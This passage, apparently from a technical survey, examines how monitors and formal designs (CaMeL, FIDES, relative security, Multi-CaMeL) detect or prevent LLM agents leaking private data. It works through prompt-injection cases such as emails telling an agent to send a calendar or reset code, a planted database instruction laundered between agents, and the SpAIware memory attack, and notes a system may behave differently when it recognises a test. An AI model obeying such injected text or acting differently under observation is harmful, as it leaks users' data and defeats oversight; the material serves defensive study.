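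A poor choice of $\alpha$ can produce a false finding. When Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the calendar task, their first analysis found a statistically significant leak that was stable across seeds. But the raw outputs contained the same slots under both conditions. Their program had counted a word that happened to appear more often under one condition. This policy did not cover differences in wording, though they could matter if a colleague learned to interpret them.

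Information can also leak through $D$ itself. If the assistant discloses, as Dana allowed, that she is busy every Tuesday at 3:00, a colleague may guess that she has a regular medical appointment. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside the problem of inferring unauthorised facts from authorised ones.

### Accepting false alarms or removing the choice

Pandey and colleagues conclude that designers have three ways to detect these violations. They can tolerate false alarms, audit the agent offline with many different contexts, or compare runs while the agent works.

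Dana could require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. A program can check this rule on a single run, and the rule leaves the assistant no choice that the hidden reason could influence. In Pandey and colleagues' terms, a monitor of single runs is enough once the ordinary checks permit no two runs that differ only because of unauthorised context. The rule would sometimes block a harmless offer of 11:00, but such false alarms may matter little, because the assistant could offer 10:00 instead.

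Such a rule is much harder to write for free text. Tom's illness might affect how the assistant describes the delay to Project A even if the summary never mentions him, and no program can specify the one correct summary.

Another approach is to withhold the reason from the part of the system that chooses. For example, a program could extract the free slots from Dana's calendar and pass only those to the model. This prevents the leak, so the theorem about detection does not apply. However, the assistant could no longer use the hidden details for legitimate purposes, such as allowing for travel time. AgentSecBench, which tested six classes of defence with two Qwen3 models, likewise links the remaining risk to whether the system removed unauthorised information or capabilities before the model generated its output.

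### The cost of comparing runs

To compare runs of Dana's assistant, a monitor would need a copy of her calendar with a different reason for the 9:00 entry. It would run the assistant on that copy without sending anything, then compare the offers from the two runs. The new reason would also have to be one that the assistant treats differently from the original. If the assistant treats interviews and medical appointments alike, replacing one with the other will not expose the leak.

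Xu tested language models as monitors on a simpler leak. A customer asks for a personal detail, and the assistant gives either that customer's value or another customer's. In the main tests both values were equally plausible, so a monitor could not tell from a single exchange whose value it was. The table gives mean balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance.

| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
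|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the one-run case with a rule, the monitor had to predict the second run and compare it with the real one. The predicted value matched the true one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, mostly because the models repeated the value they had already seen. The monitors needed both an actual second run and instructions on what to compare. The last row covers six of the nine models.

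The theorem does not explain every failure in these experiments. In another test, some leaks were obvious from one run, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught them all without false alarms, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. For the seven models tested both ways, adding a sentence to the instructions that asked whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A developer should therefore try better instructions before blaming a missed leak on the limits of single runs.

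Checking an agent that behaves randomly may take many runs. Xu proves that detecting a difference of $\varepsilon$ between two distributions takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs per condition. Ignoring the constant factor, a difference of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs and a difference of one point about 10,000. Even then the result is statistical, because an honest agent could produce any finite sample by chance.

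The monitor's accuracy also depends on which parts of the output it compares. When it compared only the requested value, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When it flagged any difference between replies, it caught 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because a language model rarely words two replies the same way. For Dana's calendar, comparing only the offered slots would be easy but would miss a hint in the greeting.

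It is also hard to show that a test contains no single-run clue. Two language models approved all 40 value pairs in an earlier version of Xu's benchmark. A simple statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the leak. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings. The corrected version assigns the two values by a fair coin flip, which guarantees that the shown value carries no clue.

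Xu notes that a system that recognises a replay may behave differently during it, as a model may in a safety test.

Mathematical verification can avoid sampling if the system has a precise model. Clarkson and Schneider show that checking a *k*-safety requirement is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on *k* copies of the system running side by side. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) report in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* that this method is very efficient for requirements on all pairs of runs, such as the purpose condition. Requirements that alternate between "for every run" and "there is a run" are much harder to check, and each alternation adds another exponential to the complexity. One such requirement is that an attacker never comes to know a secret while another agent knows that the attacker knows it.

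For a language model, the main difficulty is obtaining the precise model, because code such as the mail skill's does not determine what the agent will put in a call. Li and colleagues, who built PACE, use a probabilistic form of noninterference as a standard for comparison and do not claim that PACE achieves it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead uses two runs to disprove a security claim, a method the next section covers.

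### Tests on judges, guards and a stronger model

Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models ten versions of the calendar case, three times each, and asked them to approve or block each action. Eight models never blocked anything in the leaking runs. Kimi-K2.6 blocked at least one action in 3 of 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless trials, so it had probably not detected the leak. All nine models blocked an obvious injected instruction to forward data every time.

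When the models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The contrast illustrates the theorem but is not independent evidence for it, since approving each action was a reasonable answer to the question the models were asked. The paper does not report how often the models flagged harmless pairs of runs, so the precision of the comparison is unknown. Xu's 90.0% balanced accuracy is better evidence because that measure also penalises false alarms.

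Pandey and colleagues also assessed six published safeguards by reading their designs, without running them, and found that none compares runs with different hidden contexts. They did not include defences such as MELON and AttriGuard, which do run the agent again. But those defences change the user's request or the outside text, and they would have to change the private context instead to catch the calendar leak.

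Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none of the three kinds of violation tested. It ignored an injected instruction to forward data in 10 of 10 runs and kept to a narrow sharing permission in 10 of 10. In 80 scheduling runs, its behavior showed no dependence on the hidden reason. For each of the ten-run tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

For the scheduling test, the paper gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the rate of violations per episode. A per-episode rate is an odd measure here, because the paper's theorem shows that no single episode contains the violation. The format of the offers may also matter, since an assistant that lists every free slot can leak little through its choice of slots. The result is encouraging, but it only describes how one model behaved and doesn't show what a monitor would have caught if the model had behaved differently.

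### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Other violations also get past a guard that checks one action at a time, but a monitor that tracks the whole run can catch them. In another of Pandey and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3-30B agent handled a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limit on total disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but together they exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs.

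A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked none of the 120 control runs. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. The 22 violations are therefore evidence for giving monitors a memory, but not evidence for or against the theorem about single runs.

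*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which an agent gradually gains access to more sensitive data and then emails a summary as instructed. Its monitor tracks how much data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools are and whether its actions can be undone. It detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with a false positive rate of 11.8%.

To catch such violations, the monitor must observe everything relevant that the agent has already read and disclosed. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), records of a run need to include intermediate states as well as final results. In a study it covers, judges tried to trace security flaws in code that had passed its functional tests, and they agreed least when the record kept only the final file.

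The harm can also build up over several sessions. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that must never output all *k* shares of a secret across its runs. Dana's assistant might similarly reveal one detail of a contract in each of five conversations. Someone checking a single conversation would miss this, but could detect it from a shared record of disclosures, because all five conversations happened. In the calendar case, a record of past conversations might not include the run needed for comparison, because that run may never have taken place.

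### Facts that change between check and use

An agent may check a fact correctly but act on it after it has changed. Suppose Dana's assistant confirms that only her manager can open a shared folder, but someone gives an outsider access before the assistant saves the budget there. Both steps looked correct when the assistant chose them. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

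In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call depended on something that could have changed since an earlier one. They did not test whether attackers could exploit each of these gaps.

The paper's automatic detector, which relied on tool descriptions, found only 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the plans an agent produced. Combining two calls into one worked better, cutting the average gap between them in the Slack suite from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Together, the paper's three defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

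Even within a single step, the environment can change between an agent's decision and its action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after a browser agent has chosen where to click but before the click takes effect. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers found this weakness to be common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents.

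The monitor here needs the state at the moment of use, because a log entry written afterwards can't prevent the harm. It is safest for the tool itself to check and act in one operation. For example, the file service could save the budget only if the folder's access list still matched the version the assistant had checked.

A monitor that watches only the agent cannot provide this guarantee, because it can block the agent's tool call but cannot stop an outsider from editing the folder. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's result in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

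### Authority passed between agents

Suppose Dana's assistant asks a travel-booking agent to buy her a train ticket and passes on her permission to spend up to $200. Dana then cancels the trip, but the booking agent still has the permission and buys the ticket. The purchase matches the instructions the booking agent received, and the price is within the limit.

Pandey and colleagues' policy requires an agent to revalidate delegated authority before using it. A monitor can check this on a single run if it can see who granted which permissions to whom, for which task and until when, and any cancellations up to the moment of purchase. The researchers included delegation in their formal model but did not test it on a live agent.

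Before language models existed, Goguen and Meseguer noted that when users can pass permissions to each other, it may become hard to tell whether anyone can violate security. Their model therefore includes a table of permissions that changes as the system runs. One language model agent may pass authority to another in a sentence such as "Dana has approved this", which the second agent cannot verify without a similar record of permissions.

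If another company runs the travel agent program, Dana's monitor may see only the request that goes out and the ticket that comes back. The monitor then has to limit the program's authority before granting it, for example by using a payment card that works once and expires that evening.

Permission checks can miss leaks in a handover. Dana might allow the travel agent program to receive her travel dates but not her reason for travelling. If that reason influenced which train her assistant requested, every permission could be valid, and the leak would be detectable only by comparing this run with one in which her reason was different.

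## What can be proved about an agent system

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will ignore instructions in a stranger's email. But the program around the model is ordinary code, and people can prove properties of code. Designers therefore assume that the model may obey any instruction it reads, and try to prove that the program limits the damage. Such a proof covers every wording an attacker might try, while an attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tested.

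One way to limit the damage is to keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses tool calls. CaMeL and FIDES both do this, but CaMeL fixes the whole plan in advance and FIDES lets the model plan as it goes.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models. With Dana's request for a summary of Project A, it would work like this:

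1. A planning model receives Dana's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that searches the mailbox, obtains a summary of the results and sends it to her manager.
2. A trusted interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools.
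4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from against a security policy. For example, a policy might forbid sending private data to someone who may not read it.

This design is meant to provide control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls follow a plan determined only by trusted information. The stranger cannot make the assistant forward the budget, because the program contains no such step. But the stranger can still mislead the quarantined model, so Dana's manager might read that Project A has been cancelled. If the plan includes the step "book the room if the supplier has confirmed", untrusted text can also determine whether the assistant books it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their definition of control-flow integrity permits it.

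Fixing the plan in advance makes some tasks impossible, as the AgentDyn results showed. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because a necessary step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other failures, one agent returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the system, following its fixed plan, used it.

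### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft in which the model chooses one step at a time. Each piece of data has two labels, one for whether an outsider could have written it and one for who may read it. Text drawn from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people allowed to read every source may read it.

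On Dana's request, FIDES would work as follows:

1. The model starts with only trusted text in its context.
2. The search returns five emails. FIDES replaces the parts that outsiders could have written with variable names, so the context stays trusted.
3. The model asks an isolated model without tools to summarise the hidden text. The summary goes into another variable.
4. The model calls the mail tool with the manager's address and the name of that variable. The runtime monitor checks the labels, and if the policy allows the call, the tool receives the summary itself.

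This avoids much of the label spreading described earlier. The planning model can also send the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and receive only the answer. An attacker may be able to change that answer but cannot put an instruction in it. If the planning model reads the full email, its context becomes untrusted and the monitor restricts its later calls.

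The monitor can enforce two rules. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted information led to it. The strict version of this rule also requires the action's arguments to be trusted, but a developer can relax it so that only the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted. The second rule allows data to go only to people who are permitted to read it.

The second rule could block Dana's summary if only an email's sender and recipients may read it, as Costa and colleagues suggest for AgentDojo. The stranger's email went only to Dana, so the rule would forbid sending her manager a summary based on all five emails. The relaxed first rule alone would allow the message, because Dana asked for it.

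FIDES provides a guarantee called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the steps the agent took, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two stores of data that differ only in their secrets. Then

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means that an outside observer sees no difference. The same steps would therefore have produced the same visible data with other secrets. But the secrets may influence which steps the agent takes, and an observer may learn something from that. Noninterference would rule this out too, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid any visible action after a tool call that might read a secret.

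They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The utility figures below are averages of the four suites' results.

| Agent | Successful injections | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy enforced | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES, policy off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 0 | 50.0% |

Enforcing the policy stopped the attacks even without FIDES's variables, but it halved the number of completed tasks. Adding the variables raised the task completion rate by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

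The zeros depend on two choices by Costa and colleagues. First, they removed successes that they considered harmless or misjudged, including attacks that only changed text. AgentDojo's checks had counted three successes against FIDES with the policy enforced. Second, the researchers labelled a field untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, so the monitor had correct labels for every attack in the test. A company would have to label its mailbox without knowing where the next attack will appear.

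### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Before proving that an agent is secure, someone has to decide which disclosures are acceptable. Suppose Dana lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Noninterference would forbid this useful behaviour. A list of permitted disclosures would allow it, but someone would have to write a new list for each task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* uses the task as the standard for security. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. In the real agent, the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when the model follows them.

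A leak consists of two runs in which the attacker sends the same texts but sees different results because the secrets differ:

$$
\begin{aligned}
leak(t_1, t_2, \sigma_1, \sigma_2) \iff\; & Sec(t_1) = \sigma_1 \,\wedge\, Sec(t_2) = \sigma_2\\
\wedge\; & Act(t_1) = Act(t_2) \,\wedge\, Obs(t_1) \neq Obs(t_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

For each run, $Sec$ gives the secrets, $Act$ gives the texts the attacker sent, and $Obs$ gives what the attacker saw. The agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent also has two runs that leak the same pair of secrets. The reference agent's runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real agent's runs, but the attacker may send different emails.

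In the paper's Meeting Reply example, the attacker emails "send your calendar" instead of a meeting request, and the model follows the instruction. In Reset Code, the assistant can also read a private reset code, and the attacker tells it to include the code. The table compares what the attacker receives for two possible values of the secret.

| Example | Agent and email | First value | Second value |
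|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Reply | Real agent, "send your calendar" | Calendar 1 | Calendar 2 |
| Meeting Reply | Reference agent, same email | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meeting Reply | Reference agent, real meeting request | Calendar 1 | Calendar 2 |
| Reset Code | Real agent, "also include the reset code" | Code 1 | Code 2 |
| Reset Code | Reference agent, any email | No code | No code |

Meeting Reply is relatively secure against this injection because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. Reset Code is not, because no email makes the reference agent reveal the code.

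To prove that an agent is insecure, it is enough to find two runs that leak and show that the reference agent cannot leak the same pair of secrets. A developer can then use the two secrets and the attacker's email as a test case.

### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

The paper's main theorem concerns a monitor that withdraws certain tools, such as sending mail, when the agent first reads untrusted content. It calls this a fence. An agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

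- The fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- Nothing gives those tools back later in the run.
- Each instruction the model obeys leads to a single tool call, not a whole program.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's visible calls, but not their timing or which calls the monitor denied.
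- The run ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injected instructions forever.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor denies the call and the attacker sees nothing. The real agent then continues with its plan, as the reference agent would. A variant of the theorem allows the tools to become available again at the start of a new session, provided the session clears the model's context.

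A plan must withdraw any tool that can send data out before the assistant first reads untrusted content. If the plan withdraws the mail tool after the assistant reads a stranger's email but before it looks up a secret, the assistant could still send out private data from an earlier session.

A fence would prevent Dana's assistant from doing its job, which requires sending a summary after reading her emails. Dana could approve the message instead. If she approves only the next use of the mail tool, an injection can use that approval to send something else. Approving the exact message prevents this, but an attacker who sees when messages arrive may still learn a little. If an injection tries to send a secret that happens to match the approved text, the message goes out early, and the timing reveals the match.

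### Machine-checked verdicts on 25 agents

The paper applies the definition to 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on the attack or on what the attacker can see. Six of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attacks in the example, while the other four cover a wider class of attacks.

Several of the examples test ideas used in real defences:

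- **Marking untrusted text.** This is secure only if the model respects the marks. A model that ignores them leaks whatever the marks look like.
- **Limiting the number of messages.** If the agent may send one message, an injection can use it first to send a secret, and the monitor then blocks the legitimate reply.
- **CaMeL-style labels on data.** If the reply draws on Dana's private notes, the monitor blocks the honest reply as well as a malicious one, so the agent is secure but of little use.
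- **The same labels in a plan with a branch.** The plan sends 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is private, so both pass the check, but an injection can make the choice depend on Dana's notes.

The last example also satisfies explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES guarantees. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to stop this leak, but the paper does not model it.

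The definitions, theorems and proofs take up about 31,600 lines of code for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof. The theorems therefore follow from the definitions, but this check doesn't establish whether the definitions fit Dana's assistant.

### What a secure verdict leaves out

A monitor that denies every call is always relatively secure. The reference agent has the same monitor and can't do anything either, so the comparison does not show that the agent is useless. Developers have to test utility separately.

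Meeting Reply shows that a relatively secure agent can exceed its authority. Dana allowed the assistant to send her calendar to people who asked for a meeting, but the attacker had not asked for one. Siu and colleagues' framework would treat the assistant's action as a violation because it compares the action with what Dana authorised.

The definition can also allow a large increase in what an attacker learns. Suppose Dana's assistant lets outsiders guess a four-digit door code and tells them whether the guess is right. Normally, a wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 codes, but an injection makes the assistant send the whole code. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them. It fails the paper's stricter version, uniform relative security, which does not let the reference agent's emails depend on the secrets.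 Agents protected by a fence also meet the stricter version.

Removing a permission can change the verdict on an agent from secure to insecure. Suppose an agent emails a report to the attacker as part of its task, and an injection makes it also put the report in a web address that the attacker can see. The agent is relatively secure while it can send mail, because the reference agent also discloses the report. If the developer removes the mail tool, the reference agent no longer does so, and putting the report in the web address counts as a leak.

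The framework covers only leaks, so its verdict does not change if the supplier's document makes the assistant delete file 13 without revealing anything. The framework also excludes multi-agent systems, as well as tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents without a fixed plan, because there is no reference agent to compare them with. Dana's assistant, as first described, has no fixed plan, since its model chooses each call after reading the previous result. Its developer would have to redesign it to use the theorem.

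### Security games

Cryptographers often define security through a game. They specify what an attacker may do and what counts as winning, then try to prove that no efficient attacker wins with more than a negligible advantage.

The AIOracle framework applies this approach to AI systems, with the AI system itself as an "oracle" that can be wrong. It uses two games: the first tests whether the system gives acceptable results when nobody attacks it, and the second tests whether an attacker with specified powers can cause an unacceptable result. An assistant that refused everything would fail the first game, but relative security would not detect this problem.

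A result is acceptable if it is both helpful and harmless, but the framework's designers argue that no algorithm can define either in general. For example, "The one after your current meeting" is a correct but useless answer to "What is my next meeting?" The proofs therefore assume some standard of acceptability but give no way to compute it, so nobody can run the games to get a security score for Dana's assistant.

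The framework is more useful for dividing a system into parts. One model writes code to carry out a task, and before the code runs, a second component proves that it follows written rules. The first model has to structure and document its code well enough to check. The checker could prove that a program sends mail only to company addresses, but not that Dana's summary is good.

*AgentSecBench* defines a property that testers can partly measure. Let $o$ be an untrusted text from the attacker and $o_0$ a harmless one, and let $Bad$ be a specified violation, such as revealing another customer's record. The property requires

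$$\bigl|\Pr[Bad \mid o] - \Pr[Bad \mid o_0]\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } L(o) = L(o_0)$$

where $L$ is the permitted leakage, the part of the text that the policy allows the agent to use. If Dana asks for a summary of a document, its contents may affect the summary but must not make a forbidden action more likely. Unlike relative security, this definition covers harmful actions as well as leaks, but someone must specify $L$ and $Bad$ for each application.

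The benchmark tests three kinds of violation: following an instruction in a document, revealing another customer's secret and choosing a forbidden tool. It also records whether a defence removed the secret or the forbidden tool's name before the model could read it.

With two small Qwen3 models, violations occurred in 18 of 48 attacked runs without a defence and in 21 of 48 when markers identified the untrusted text. There were no violations with a combination of defences that removed the relevant text every time. That result was almost guaranteed, because the checker looked for exact strings that were no longer in the models' input. The checker would also have missed a secret revealed in other words.

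The framework combines these measurements into an upper limit on the rate of harmful actions:

$$\text{risk} \le r\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the defence leaves the dangerous text visible, $\delta$ the chance that the model produces the violation without seeing that text, and $r$ the chance that a final check misses a violation. If $q$ is 10%, $r$ is 5% and $\delta$ is zero, the risk is at most 0.5%. But $q$ is estimated from the attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker would choose text that the defence misses, which could raise $q$ to 100% and the maximum risk to 5%, or higher if the attacker could also evade the final check.

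### Guarantees for several agents

Protecting each agent does not necessarily protect a system made of several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinator gave work to one agent that searched a database and another that sent notifications. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

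The first two agents followed their original plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

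A theorem also shows that the problem is general. It covers any system of two or more agents arranged in a tree, with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents can pass a tool's result on in a later request. In every such system, some user request will let untrusted data influence an agent's plan. The theorem does not establish how often ordinary requests have this effect.

Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data when one agent calls another. For example, the coordinator would write "Send the provided content to the recipient" and pass the summary separately as a variable. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variable keeps its provenance labels. The planning models therefore read only trusted text, so the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan for the whole system.

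On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. The two CaMeL designs differed by only about nine of 4,745 cases, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so the worked attack and the proof are much stronger evidence for Multi-CaMeL than these rates are. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower with Multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL in each agent.

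The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. The current code may also fall short of the design, because CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it. Such a value could end up in an instruction.

### Assumptions to establish before relying on a proof

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* lists seven assumptions that its theorems make about the deployed system:

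| Assumption | What the deployer must establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | The model chooses each step itself |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | The agent has a browser outside the monitor's control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The program loads emails before it consults the monitor |
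| Silent denials | A blocked call has no effect that the attacker can see | An error message or public log reveals the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | An instruction saved in memory returns in the next session |
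| Trusted channels | Outsiders cannot write to sources that the proof treats as trusted | The calendar accepts invitations from anyone |

An attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware broke the assumption that each session starts fresh. A web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, which caused it to leak the user's messages in later conversations. The paper proposes treating memory as untrusted, so that an agent also loses access to the dangerous tools when it loads memory.

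CaMeL and FIDES need further assumptions. Their planning models read the tool descriptions, so a malicious add-on could influence the plan through its description. The labels and policies must also be right, and the plan must match what the user meant. If Dana has two managers and the planning model picks the wrong one, every check could pass and the summary would still go to the wrong person.
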